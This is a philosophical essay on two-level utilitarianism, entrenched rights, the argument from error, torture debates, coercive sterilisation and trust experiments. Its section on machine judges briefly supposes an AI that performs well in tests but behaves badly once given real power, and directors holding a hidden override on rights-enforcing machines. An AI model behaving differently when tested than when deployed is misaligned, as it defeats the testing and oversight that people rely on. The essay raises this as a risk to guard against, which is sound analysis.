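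A total utilitarian should worry about the objection that nobody can do what Hare calls critical thinking. Principles for a whole society affect an indefinite number of present and future people, and no human being knows what it is like to be each of them. Mackie thought that people who tried would present guesswork as calculation. He suggested that critical thinking should be a real process of negotiation and debate between groups that keep their own aims. Hare agreed that only God or an archangel could do critical thinking perfectly, but said that somebody has to do it somehow, because we can't use our intuitions to check our intuitions. He also asked what could constrain Mackie's negotiators, once they had all stated their claims, other than a rule that they must accept the outcome whichever position they turned out to occupy. Mackie admitted that realistic negotiations would have to take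 some account of each side's bargaining strength.

### A constitution on two levels

Hare was writing about individuals, but the same structure fits a state. A bill of rights serves as the intuitive level. It is short and general, and a police officer who thinks torturing a suspect would do more good than harm may not override it. The people who write and amend the constitution do the critical thinking. In *Types of Intuition* (London Review of Books), Nagel describes freedom of religion, freedom of thought and bans on torture as boundaries that people sense before any cost-benefit calculation. He allows that one can more or less plausibly justify the corresponding legal rules by their long-term costs and benefits.

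A state has one advantage over a person in keeping to a rule. A person has to rely on compunction to restrain the same mind that is inventing an excuse. In a state, the official who wants an exception usually can't grant it, and if an amendment takes several years, tempers have time to cool.

On the other hand, the drafters of a constitution aren't archangels. Anyone drawing up a rights floor during the transition would be choosing for everyone who came afterwards, which is the task Mackie thought nobody could perform. The drafters would also probably be negotiating, with the stronger parties getting more of what they wanted. So we should expect their list of guarantees to contain mistakes, including some that favor those parties.

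Even if nobody can ever amend the floor, situations that Hare thought called for critical thinking will still arise. Suppose a series of failed harvests leaves too little food to give everyone the guaranteed minimum. People's guarantees then conflict, and the text may not settle who goes short. The drafters could try to rank every claim in advance, but Hare warned that principles lengthened to cover conflicts soon become unmanageable. Even if enforcers could remember all the clauses, the drafters would first have to foresee the conflicts.

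They could instead let the enforcers interpret the text as new cases come up. But whoever decides that "minimum" means less in a famine is weighing one person's interests against another's. Critical thinking would continue, but the enforcers would do it and nobody could overrule them. If the enforcers were machines, much would depend on whether they could come close to being archangels.

Hare insisted that the principles we grew up with can't justify themselves, because we can always ask whether our upbringing was the best we could have had. Likewise, a constitutional clause that forbids anyone to reconsider it may be wise, but later generations can't learn that from the clause itself.

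Hare's theory allows critical thinkers to adopt a rule against ever reconsidering the floor, if they expect later generations to reason badly about rights. But his reasons for keeping to principles are mostly haste, stress, ignorance and self-interest, and some of these vary over time. They would be about as bad as they ever get during the transition, when some groups are gaining power and others are losing it. That is a good reason to bar changes to the floor for as long as the upheaval lasts, and perhaps for a generation afterwards. It is a much weaker reason to bind people who live in calmer times and know more, especially when the drafters were working under pressure.

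### Keeping a rule that you know is only useful

Suppose a total utilitarian accepts an absolute ban on torture because she thinks people who accept it do more good. Under total utilitarianism no ban is absolute, so she has committed herself to a principle that is false by her own theory. If she treats the ban as a rule of thumb, she will break it when strongly tempted, but to treat it as absolute she has to avoid thinking about why she adopted it.

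Hare compared the interrogator to a commander in battle, who can think at once about tactical details, the aim of victory and principles such as concentrating his forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the comparison works for rules of thumb, which a commander drops as soon as they stop helping him win, and Hare had said that moral principles were different. Williams, whom the entry quotes, argued that moral reactions are a way of seeing a situation. The interrogator sees the prisoner as a person she must not hurt, and according to Williams, she can't do that while also seeing her own reaction as a mere means to satisfying as many preferences as possible.

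McDonough (1992) argues in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that the two levels would clash constantly. Principles often conflict, and even a simple one such as being nice to your friends takes judgement to apply. Hare himself came to accept that we should apply utilitarian thinking to almost all our acts to some degree. So he can't say that we rarely need the archangel's critical thinking, and people brought up on his theory would have to hold two opposed sets of standards at once. McDonough calls this "schizophrenic", using the word loosely for a divided mind. He points out that on Hare's method the weak preferences of many slave owners could outweigh the intense preferences of a few slaves. Someone who had learned to find slavery abhorrent would then have to treat that feeling as irrelevant.

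A two-level utilitarian might try to keep the two ways of thinking apart by doing her critical thinking on quiet evenings and forgetting about it during the day. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) questions whether this can work and calls it "a sort of mystification" even if it does.

I think a better answer is that the interrogator can remember why she accepted the ban and still obey it, because she accepted it knowing that her judgement in the interrogation room would be unreliable. She can think, "This looks like an exception, but it would look like one to nearly everybody in my position, and most of them would be wrong." That thought gives her a utilitarian reason to keep the rule when she most needs one, and the compunction Hare describes also makes her reluctant to break it. But this depends on her believing that she is unreliable. If she became certain, with good reason,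 that this case was a true exception, only her reluctance would hold her back, and by her own theory she should ignore it.

Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), tried to show how someone could live with this. His sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading a life with good results, but doesn't necessarily make decisions by thinking about results. Railton's example is Juan, who has to live apart from his wife, Linda, and makes an extra trip to see her when she seems low. The money might have done more good if he had sent it to a charity digging a well. But if Juan were the kind of man who could leave Linda alone with her troubles for the sake of the well, he might do less good over his whole life. So he should keep his character, even though it sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing. But Railton requires that Juan would change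 how he lived if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

This requirement seems to me the most attractive feature of the view. Juan doesn't have to regard his love for Linda as a tool, yet his commitment to doing good still has some control over his life as a whole. A society that took the same approach to a rights floor would respect people's rights without constantly asking whether doing so was beneficial, but would change the floor if it learned that the floor was doing serious harm. A society with a permanent floor could still respect rights out of habit, but it could not stay ready to change the floor.

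Pettit's *The Consequentialist Can Recognise Rights* (1988) gives a different reason for not calculating. I can give you some benefits only if I stop asking whether to provide them. If I leave you alone only as long as my calculations favour it, you are not secure, even if they favour it every day of your life. A consequentialist who wants others to have a secure claim against her therefore has to bind herself. Hare's reasons for principles would mostly disappear if we were archangels, but Pettit's would remain, because even perfect calculation could leave people insecure.

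Pettit's argument therefore supports strong entrenchment more than Hare's does. But for a total utilitarian, security is one benefit among others, and a slow, difficult repeal procedure might provide most of that security.

### Government House

Sidgwick concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* that, for a utilitarian, it could be right to do in secret, or recommend privately, something that it would be wrong to recommend in public. He added that it would be better if this opinion itself did not become widely known. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, called the outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that understands the real reasons for the rules and a population that obeys them.

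Hare can say that this doesn't apply to him, since everyone is supposed to be an archangel on some occasions and a prole on others. McDonough isn't convinced, and compares Hare's principles to Plato's noble lies. But the main reasons for firm principles, unlike a lie, don't have to be hidden. People who read that a ban on torture exists because officials are bad at spotting real exceptions will have no less reason to support it. Mill published his account of rights, and a constitution's preamble could also explain the reasons for the rights it guarantees.

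The charge that two-level utilitarianism creates two castes does apply to some constitutions. If only the founding generation can ever think critically about the floor of guaranteed rights, then the founders are one caste and all later generations are the other. Secrecy would make this worse. Suppose a company built the machines that enforced a permanent floor, and its directors kept a hidden way to suspend the guarantees whenever they judged that enough well-being was at stake. A strict two-level utilitarian might even advise them to keep it, if she trusted their judgement and was sure that nobody would find out. Everyone else would believe that the floor was permanent and would have no reason to build defences against the directors.

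## The argument from error: when a fixed rule beats case-by-case judgement

Hare's interrogator keeps to the ban on torture because she expects her own judgement to fail her in the interrogation room. The argument from error extends her reasoning to a whole society:

1. Very few of the rights violations that people propose would really raise total well-being.
2. The people who decide on these proposals can't reliably pick out those few, because they lack information and often have something to gain.
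3. A mistaken violation does serious harm.
4. So a society that forbids all such violations will usually do better than one that allows whichever ones its officials approve.

Someone who accepts the argument from error can admit that a fixed rule will sometimes block a rights violation that would have done good. They need only hold that these missed benefits add up to less than the harm from mistaken violations under case-by-case judgement.

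Hare blamed bad judgement mainly on haste, stress, ignorance and self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding out what an act would lead to can also cost more than the decision is worth, and even well-informed people make mistakes when the sums are complicated. The point about the cost of information applies mainly to small decisions, since it would be worth a long inquiry to find out whether killing somebody would do any good. But the other reasons apply with full force to an official who wants to torture a suspect tonight. He has to guess what the suspect knows, whether he would reveal it, what would happen otherwise, and what the habit of torturing would do to the police. (The encyclopedia adds that people who expect others to calculate may stop trusting them, which is a separate argument.)

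### How good would the judges have to be?

Suppose officials receive 100,000 proposals to violate someone's rights for the general good, and one in 1,000 would do more good than harm. That makes 100 beneficial proposals and 99,900 harmful ones. Careful officials might approve 95% of the beneficial proposals and only 5% of the harmful ones. They would then approve 95 beneficial violations and 4,995 harmful ones. Only about 1.9% of the violations they approved would do more good than harm, even though they judged 95% of the proposals correctly.

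Let *G* be the gain from a beneficial violation and *C* the loss from a harmful one. Compared with a society that forbids all violations, the society that allows exceptions gains 95*G* and loses 4,995*C*. Allowing exceptions therefore increases total welfare only if *G* is more than about 53 times *C*. If a true exception did ten times as much good as a mistake did harm, the society would gain 950 units of welfare for every 4,995 it lost.

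More generally, let *p* be the share of proposals that are beneficial, *t* the share of beneficial proposals that officials approve, and *f* the share of harmful proposals that they approve. Exceptions pay when

*G*/*C* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/*t*).

The first part of the right-hand side is the odds against a proposal being beneficial, and the second measures how badly officials confuse harmful proposals with beneficial ones.

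These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *p*. If one proposal in 100 were beneficial, *G* would have to be only about five times *C*, and if one in 20 were, *G* would only have to equal *C*. So a defender of the fixed rule must show both that officials make mistakes and that beneficial violations are rare. Their rarity seems plausible for torture and killing, because there is usually some less terrible way to get the same benefit. It is less plausible for the bar on forced alteration of the body, which might rule out compulsory treatment for a dangerous infectious disease. The argument from error works best for a narrowly worded guarantee that already excludes the cases in which interference commonly does good.

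If one proposal in 1,000 is beneficial and officials approve 95% of those, the case for the rule depends on how many harmful proposals they let through:

| Share of harmful proposals approved | Exceptions pay if *G*/*C* is more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53 |
| 1% | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.11 |

Getting better at recognising good proposals hardly helps. If officials approved all 100 instead of 95, the number of harmful proposals they approve for each good one would fall only from 53 to 50. But if approving a good proposal does as much good as approving a harmful one does harm, case-by-case judgement beats the fixed rule once officials approve fewer than about one in 1,050 harmful proposals.

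On paper, this standard is easy to meet. Suppose two officials judge each proposal independently and both must approve it. Harmful proposals then get through 0.25% of the time and beneficial ones 90% of the time, so *G* needs to be only 2.8 times *C*. If three officials must all approve, allowing exceptions is worthwhile even if a true exception gains only a sixth of what a mistake loses. If this worked in practice, a total utilitarian should replace the rule with a committee.

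Requiring several officials to agree works only if they make different mistakes. If they all read the same police file and share the same fear of the same group, the third will probably repeat the first one's error. O'Rourke, Chaudhri and Nyland cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in *Torture, Slippery Slopes, Intellectual Apologists, and Ticking Bombs*. The court meets in secret to rule on the US government's requests for surveillance, and in 2002 it approved all 1,228 applications it received. That doesn't prove that the judges were careless, since government lawyers may submit only the applications they expect to win. But a check that never rejects anything can't reduce the number of mistakes.

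How bad a mistake is also depends partly on one's theory of value. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, describes a problem for utilitarians that he calls replaceability. If only the total matters, killing someone causes no loss as long as another person with an equally good life comes into existence instead. A total utilitarian who accepts this must assign a lower *C* to mistaken killings, at least when she expects a replacement. Other people's grief and fear would still count, but her case for a right to life would be weaker than her case against torture, because creating a happy person offsets anyone's agony in the total but does not undo it.

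### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

Officials pursue the proposals that look best. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that choosing this way produces errors even when nobody is biased.

Suppose an analyst compares three policies that are all worth nothing. Her estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so if she chooses the policy with the highest estimate, she will on average expect a gain of 0.85 and get nothing. With thirty worthless policies, the highest estimate would average about two units. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest one is probably too high, because an upward error makes an estimate more likely to come out highest.

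The disappointment gets smaller when some options really are better than others, but not as quickly as Smith and Winkler first reported. They explained in a correction (2007) that an error in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

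Options whose effects are hardest to estimate are the most likely to be ranked best by luck, because their estimates contain the largest errors. Rights violations are particularly prone to this. It is fairly easy to estimate what a vaccination clinic will achieve, because there have been many clinics, but far harder to estimate the effects of interning a minority or altering people's minds.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which starts from what options of this kind usually achieve and moves only part of the way towards the new estimate. Suppose violations of a certain type do 100 units of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and an official's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 100. The correct weight on his estimate is 50² / (50² + 100²), or one fifth. If he estimates that a proposal will do 150 units of good, which is 250 better than average,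 he should move up from the average by only 50 and expect the proposal to do 50 units of harm. He should expect a benefit only if his original estimate is above 400.

An official who made this correction honestly would not need a fixed rule. But the result depends on which earlier cases he compares his proposal with, and if he wants it to go ahead, he will find reasons why it isn't like the ones that failed. A fixed rule is a much cruder correction, but he can't adjust it to suit the case in front of him.

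### Two sterilisation campaigns

American supporters of compulsory sterilisation made a case that a utilitarian would recognise. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise inmates of its institutions whom it considered hereditarily "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the public could ask its best citizens to die for their country, it could ask for lesser sacrifices from people who "sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover the operation. Mackie described this danger, that people will treat a justified exception as a precedent for an unjustified one.

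The state's evidence was mostly wrong. Carrie Buck, the young woman in the case, said she became pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her. The state claimed that her baby, Vivian, had inherited a mental defect, but Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died at eight. The legal historian Paul Lombardo found that Buck's lawyer barely defended her and had close ties to the institution that wanted to sterilise her. Several courts reviewed the decision, but they all relied on the same one-sided record, so each review added little. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

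India's campaign was much larger. During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended many civil liberties, officials believed that rapid population growth was keeping the country poor. They set sterilisation targets, withheld pay and other benefits from people who didn't comply, and in some places used the police to round up men. Doctors carried out about eight million sterilisations in 1976–77. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations. The government lost the 1977 election, and the following year the number of sterilisations fell below one million because people had come to distrust family planning altogether. An official who had counted the births prevented but not this reaction would have badly overestimated the benefits. India's fertility rate has since fallen to about replacement level without another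 campaign like it.

A total utilitarian has a further reason to doubt the calculation. The people whose births the campaign prevented might well have had lives worth living, and she counts the absence of those lives as a loss. Even if everything had gone to plan, whether the campaign raised total well-being would depend on how much an extra person reduces everyone else's well-being, which economists still debate.

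Still, we remember these campaigns because they went so badly. A fair test would also include cases where a government overrode people's rights and did more good than harm, possibly including fines for people who refused vaccination during a smallpox epidemic. History is strong evidence that officials misjudge violations and that their mistakes do serious harm, but much weaker evidence about whether the share of violations that are beneficial is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 20.

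### The argument over torture

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several lawyers and philosophers argued that torture could sometimes be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view are often consequentialists, and the classic utilitarian case is Jeremy Bentham's, from 1804. *Not Enough Official Torture in the World?* (Bagaric and Clarke, 2005) proposes legalising torture in certain circumstances to prevent serious harm to others. Its main example is the ticking bomb, in which the police have caught a terrorist who knows where a bomb is, and many people will die unless he tells them.

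Bagaric and Clarke called torture "an excellent means of gathering information", but Rumney, in *Is Coercive Interrogation of Terrorist Suspects Effective?*, points out that they rely on a single example. German police threatened a kidnapper with violence, and he told them where to find the child, whom he had already killed. Rumney also notes that, by Bagaric and Clarke's own account, their ticking-bomb case has not occurred.

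In *A utilitarian argument against torture interrogation of terrorists*, Arrigo (2004) accepts that results are what matter and examines three explanations of how torture is supposed to produce the truth. In what she calls the animal instinct model, a person in pain tells the truth to make it stop. In the cognitive failure model, torture wears the person down until they can no longer keep up a lie. In the data processing model, interrogators torture many people and analysts piece the fragments together.

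Someone being tortured may be able to stop the pain with a plausible lie as easily as with the truth. A 1963 CIA interrogation manual, quoted by Rumney, warns that intense pain is "quite likely to produce false confessions" and that checking them wastes time. In a ticking-bomb case, a suspect only has to send the police to the wrong address once or twice to use up the time available. Some psychologists also think that wearing a prisoner down damages his memory as much as his will to resist. A 1983 CIA manual says this objection has some validity, but that a prisoner will probably not often become too confused to know whether his own confession is true. And torturing large numbers of people for fragments of information means torturing many who know nothing, unlike the single guilty terrorist in the ticking-bomb example.

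The historical record also offers little support for torture. Arrigo cites a study of 625 French court cases, from the 1500s to the mid-1700s, in which between 67% and 95% of those tortured did not confess, depending on the province. She counts these cases as errors, but some of the accused must have been innocent and right not to confess. The figures therefore show that torture often failed to make people talk, but they don't measure how often it failed to get the truth from someone who knew it.

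Defenders of coercive interrogation have better evidence than the German case. The Israeli authorities claim that it prevented ninety planned attacks. Rumney replies that outsiders can't verify this, and B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, adds that nobody knows what other methods would have achieved. Rumney finds a similar weakness in the case of Abdul Hakim Murad, which is often cited as an example of successful torture. Police in the Philippines caught Murad in 1995 with plans for a bombing. The historian Alfred McCoy argues that they got everything important in the first few minutes, when they seized his laptop, before they tortured him for 67 days.

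The best-documented recent programme is the CIA's. A US Senate committee concluded that its methods were not an effective way to get accurate information, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Read the Senate Committee’s summary on CIA interrogation and detention* (2015). Six of the committee's Republican members, who took no part in the study, disagreed. KEYT, a local television station, quotes them as having "no doubt" that the programme saved lives. The two sides agree more about who was held than about what the interrogations achieved. The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report* summarises the finding that at least 26 of the 119 known detainees (22%) did not meet the required standard for detention. Whether a man meets that standard is much easier to judge than whether torturing him will save lives.

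Arrigo also argues that a torture programme, even one that starts with precise limits, leads to breakdowns in health care, medical research, the police, the courts and the army, whatever its original moral purpose. O'Rourke and colleagues make the same point about France's use of torture in Algeria, which spread through the security services and drove civilians to support the rebels. They also observe that Bagaric and Clarke begin with guilty terrorists and end up allowing the torture of innocent people who have relevant information. These are reasons to expect that, in the model, both the number of proposals and the share of mistaken approvals will rise once exceptions are legal.

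Bagaric and Clarke have a reply that the model leaves out. Many governments already torture people in secret, so a ban doesn't prevent every violation, and legal control might reduce the total. O'Rourke and colleagues call this absurd and compare it to licensing crime. That comparison doesn't settle the matter for a total utilitarian, who would license a crime if doing so led to fewer victims. O'Rourke and colleagues' evidence that torture spreads where governments allow it is a better answer, though it doesn't cover every possible kind of legal control.

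### Rare cases with enormous gains

In the model, every true exception brings the same gain, but some could matter far more than others. Suppose one of the 100,000 proposals would save a city, a benefit a million times as large as the harm from one mistake. Allowing exceptions gives a 95% chance of saving the city. That far outweighs the harm from the 4,995 mistakes, so the society with the fixed rule does far worse.

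Officials, however, can judge a proposal only by claims about its value. Once they start approving violations that might save a city, people will bring them more proposals that supposedly would save one. Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, describes how this happens in arguments about torture. The ticking-bomb example gets people to admit that saving some number of lives would justify torture. After that they argue only about the number, and the scale of a possible terrorist attack tends to decide the argument in favour of torture.

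How well this reply works depends on how often such claims are true. If one in a million is true, and officials are as accurate as before, exceptions do more good than harm on average when the gain is more than about 53,000 times the harm of a mistake. A gain of a million times the harm is well above that threshold, and the rule would be better in that case only if fewer than about one in 19 million of these claims were true. In general, for the rule to remain better as the promised gains grow, the claims must become less credible at least as fast.

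For many claims, a larger estimated gain seems to call for more doubt. It is easy to add another zero to an estimate, and we should expect the largest errors in the proposals with the largest estimated gains. The harm from mistakes can also be enormous. A government that forcibly altered its citizens' minds to prevent a war could be wrong about the war and do permanent damage, so if we assume larger possible gains, we must also allow for greater harm from mistakes.

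Some claims about enormous dangers have good evidence from many independent sources, as when laboratories in several countries identify the same new virus. The argument from error gives a total utilitarian no reason to ignore those claims. It supports something like Hooker's disaster clause, provided that people outside the government can check that the disaster is real. Some writers have tried to set conditions for exceptions that would allow torture. Casebeer's *Torture Interrogation of Terrorists*, for example, proposes a "theory of exceptions" with very strict safeguards. Such conditions are only useful if the people applying them can tell when they are met, and in the ticking-bomb example almost everything that matters is known only to the suspect and the police.

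### A machine that judges well enough

The argument so far assumes fallible human judges. Hare's archangel would not need the rule, and an AI system could do without it even if it sometimes made mistakes. If a true exception does as much good as a mistake does harm, the system only has to approve fewer than one in 1,050 harmful proposals. If a true exception does ten times as much good as a mistake does harm, one in 110 is good enough. A system that approved only one in 10,000 would justify dropping the rule even if a true exception did only an eighth as much good as a mistake did harm. Someone who defends rights only because people judge badly would have to admit that such a system should be free to violate them.

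She can reasonably ask how anyone would know that the machine was this good. Suppose testers gave it harmful proposals and counted how many it approved. To be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in 1,050, they would need about 3,150 test cases with no wrong approvals. That number is manageable, but they would have to know the right answer in each case. It took decades to find out how wrong the courts had been about Carrie Buck. If people can't reliably judge whether a violation would do good, they can't check the machine by comparing its answers with their own.

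Testers could check simpler predictions instead, such as whether a suspect lives where the machine predicts. Years of accurate predictions would be some evidence that it could be trusted with harder questions. But as long as the ban holds, nobody can observe the results of the violations it recommends, so its most important predictions would remain untested. The transition would also present it with situations unlike any in its record. And if its developers had failed to give it the goals they intended, it might answer well in tests but badly once it had real power.

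The machine would also depend on what people told it. If the police gave it a file that left out the evidence in a suspect's favour, it could reason perfectly and still approve torturing an innocent man. People could rely on its judgement only if they trusted the whole process that supplied its information.

People bound by the machine's decisions would usually hear of them from whoever ran it. In his reply to Mackie, Hare quotes Thomas Hobbes on people who say that God has spoken to them. Hobbes wrote that God can speak to a man, but that nobody else is obliged to believe it, since the man "may erre, and (which is more) may lie". A government that says its machine has approved an exception is in much the same position, unless the people it wants to harm, or someone they trust, can examine the machine and its information.

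The argument from error justifies a ban only while judges are unreliable or nobody can verify that they are reliable. Once people can verify that judges are reliable, the argument gives them no reason to keep the rule, which seriously limits its support for a permanent guarantee.

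## The argument from trust: relying on agents who will not recalculate

Pettit's point about security applies even to a judge whom everyone knows to be infallible. If she always does what is best overall, she will sometimes do something terrible to one of the people she judges, and none of them knows who it will be. People plan their lives around what they expect others to do, so fear of such a judge could make them worse off even if she never harmed anyone.

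Philosophers call gains and losses of this kind expectation effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary society in which everyone tries to make every moral decision by calculating the overall good, and everyone knows that the others are biased towards themselves and their families. Each person might fear that others would lie, steal, break promises or even commit assault whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best. Promises would be of little use, since whoever made one could always find a reason to break it.

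This is easy to believe of biased people. Philosophers disagree about whether trust would also collapse among people who calculate perfectly.

### Could perfect calculators trust each other?

D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that it would. He claimed that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse results than following ordinary moral rules, "quite independently of the misapplication of that principle". MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* reconstructs his argument in eleven steps, which come down to five:

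1. Telling the truth and keeping promises are useful because people expect them.
2. Perfect act-utilitarians tell the truth only when doing so has the best results.
3. Telling the truth has the best results only if the listener expects the truth.
4. The listener expects the truth only if she thinks the speaker believes that she expects it.
5. Neither of them has any reason to form the first expectation, so the listener learns nothing from what the speaker tells her.

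Suppose Mira asks Jon whether there is a late train on Monday, and each knows that the other is a perfect act-utilitarian. If Jon tells the truth and Mira believes him, she gets home, which is worth 10 units. If he lies and she assumes he is lying, she also gets home. If she believes a lie or disbelieves the truth, she gets nothing. Let *q* be the probability that Mira will take Jon at his word. The truth is then worth 10*q* on average and a lie is worth 10(1 − *q*), so Jon should tell the truth only if *q* is above one half. The fact that both are utilitarians does not make *q* that high.

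The philosopher Peter Singer replied in 1972 that there is usually one way to tell the truth and many ways to lie. Suppose Mira asks Jon which of five buses goes to her street, and she believes his answer with probability *q*. If he names the right bus, she catches it with probability *q*. If he names a wrong one, she catches the right bus only if she disbelieves him and then guesses correctly among the other four, which has probability (1 − *q*)/4. Telling the truth is therefore better as long as *q* is above one fifth. Mira can work this out too, which gives her a reason to believe him.

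The MIT notes object that the train question has only two answers. Singer thought one could always rephrase a question to allow more answers, but adding options about whether the moon is made of cheese would not help, because both people would ignore them. Still, two people who were used to hearing the truth about buses would have some reason to expect it about trains.

David Lewis made a broader reply in the same year. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argued that Hodgson tacitly assumed his utilitarians could reason only from the facts stated in the example. Real people also know how others have behaved in the past. If Jon and Mira grew up among truthful people, *q* starts close to 1, and Jon does best by telling the truth.

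Adrian Piper's chapter *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* rejects this solution and argues that no version of an ideal act-utilitarian society is consistent if everyone knows the principle that everyone follows. One difficulty is that people may lose the expectations they formed under ordinary morality once they learn that nobody follows it any more. But a total utilitarian alive today doesn't have to create trust from nothing, so Lewis's reply seems good enough for truth-telling.

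It works less well for promises. Singer proposed that an act-utilitarian's promise could mean roughly "I expect to do this, unless it turns out to have worse results, and I know that you will now count on it". The MIT notes answer that this is closer to a forecast than a promise, and that the listener would have less firm expectations. Singer added that utilitarians would have a reason to keep promises because promising is a useful practice. But a single broken promise hardly weakens the practice, and one that nobody discovers doesn't weaken it at all. Hodgson thought that people who trained themselves to keep promises even when they calculated that breaking them would have better results would already have given up part of act-utilitarianism.

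A two-level utilitarian can accept that last point, because she never wanted people to calculate all the time. If Hodgson was right, she has another reason not to want it. Philosophers are still making similar arguments. The abstract of a talk at the AAP 2026 philosophy conference calls act-consequentialists "deeply untrustworthy" and defends special obligations by their good consequences.

### Whom people trust with their money

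Since 2016, psychologists have tested whether ordinary people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save more. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, used a trust game in which an investor decides how much of a small sum to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to send back. Before playing, each investor read how the partner had answered a moral dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In the trapdoor version, a switch drops him onto the track instead. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In another dilemma, enemy troops are about to capture and torture a trapped soldier, who begs his commander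 not to leave him to that fate.

| Dilemma | Investors | Share sent to a partner who would not kill | Share sent to a partner who would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% (difference not significant) |
| Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

Psychologists often report such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. For the footbridge dilemma, *d* for money sent was 0.73 in the hypothetical game and 0.46 with real money. Everett and colleagues repeated the real-money study with 740 people, some of whom read the switch dilemma instead. This time *d* was 0.31 for the footbridge, and they again found no significant difference for the switch. The gap is real, but it was fairly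 small in the largest sample.

The soldier dilemma matters most for a rights floor. In it, investors sent more money to the partner who would kill than to the one who said that killing is just wrong. In a follow-up with 454 people, the researchers varied what the soldier wanted. Investors sent more to partners who followed his wishes, whether he asked to die or to live, and the reasons those partners gave made no significant difference. People seem to have trusted those who respected the person at risk more than those who followed a rule without exceptions.

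Psychologists call the refusal to kill in these dilemmas "deontological" because it fits the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation published by Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Crockett whether people like deontology or simply like trustworthy people. She replied that people can't see inside each other's heads, so they infer how someone will treat them from that person's judgements.

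Those inferences may be wrong. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) also looked at what the partners did. Investors were more willing to trust partners who had refused to drop the stranger, but those partners returned 33% of the money and the others returned 34%. In a second study, people expected refusers to give a stranger 30% of a small sum and the others to give 24%, but they actually gave 22% and 24%. Only 72 people played the partner in the first study, so it could have missed a modest difference. Capraro and colleagues also describe a similar study in which refusers did contribute more to a group project. If a moral stance earns trust but doesn't predict conduct, people may eventually learn to ignore it.

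### Do people just trust those who agree with them?

FORRT's atlas of replications records a 2017 study by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets as a successful replication of the 2016 result. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reached a different conclusion. A journal approved the plan for this study before the researchers collected any data. They recruited 1,400 people and analysed 930, mostly because 425 had failed a comprehension question that may have been confusing. The full sample gave nearly the same results.

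Each participant played eight trust games with partners who had judged versions of a single dilemma, in which a doctor can save several patients from a gas leak by diverting the gas towards one soldier. Investors who would divert the gas sent about 2.7 more credits, out of ten, to partners who agreed with them than to partners who didn't. Investors who would not divert it sent about 1.5 fewer credits to partners who would than to partners who wouldn't. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so on average participants trusted the utilitarian partners more. Whether the harm to the soldier was a means of saving the patients or only a side effect made no detectable difference, although Everett and colleagues had thought this distinction explained their own results.

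The 2023 study used only one dilemma, but Bostyn and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot study of 272 people that included the footbridge dilemma, and they note that it also appears in later work by Everett's group. In the original 2016 studies, by contrast, people who would push the stranger themselves mostly showed no preference. So people distrust those who would sacrifice someone in a way most people reject, but it is much less clear that they distrust utilitarian reasoning as such.

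Bostyn and colleagues conclude that policymakers who cause harm for the greater good can probably keep the public's trust if most people agree with them. This weakens the argument from trust for a rights floor. If a majority would happily sacrifice an unpopular minority, a government that did so might lose very little trust. The minority would stop trusting it, but, as with Lawlor's chosen donors, the gains to everyone else might outweigh a small group's fear.

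### A person's character and a country's guarantee

A rights floor requires people to rely on courts, police, armies and perhaps machines for decades, whoever is in charge, rather than to trust a stranger's character. People seem to look for different things in different roles. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett and colleagues (2018) reported four studies with 2,086 people that separated two parts of utilitarian thinking, the willingness to harm one person for the sake of others and impartial concern for everyone, including strangers. Capraro and colleagues report that, when impartial concern meant volunteering for a cause instead of helping a relative, people preferred the person who helped the relative as a friend or spouse but the impartial one as a political leader. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* found that people see those who refuse to sacrifice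 someone as warm and those who would do it as competent. People may want competence more than warmth in a finance minister, but perhaps not in a prison governor.

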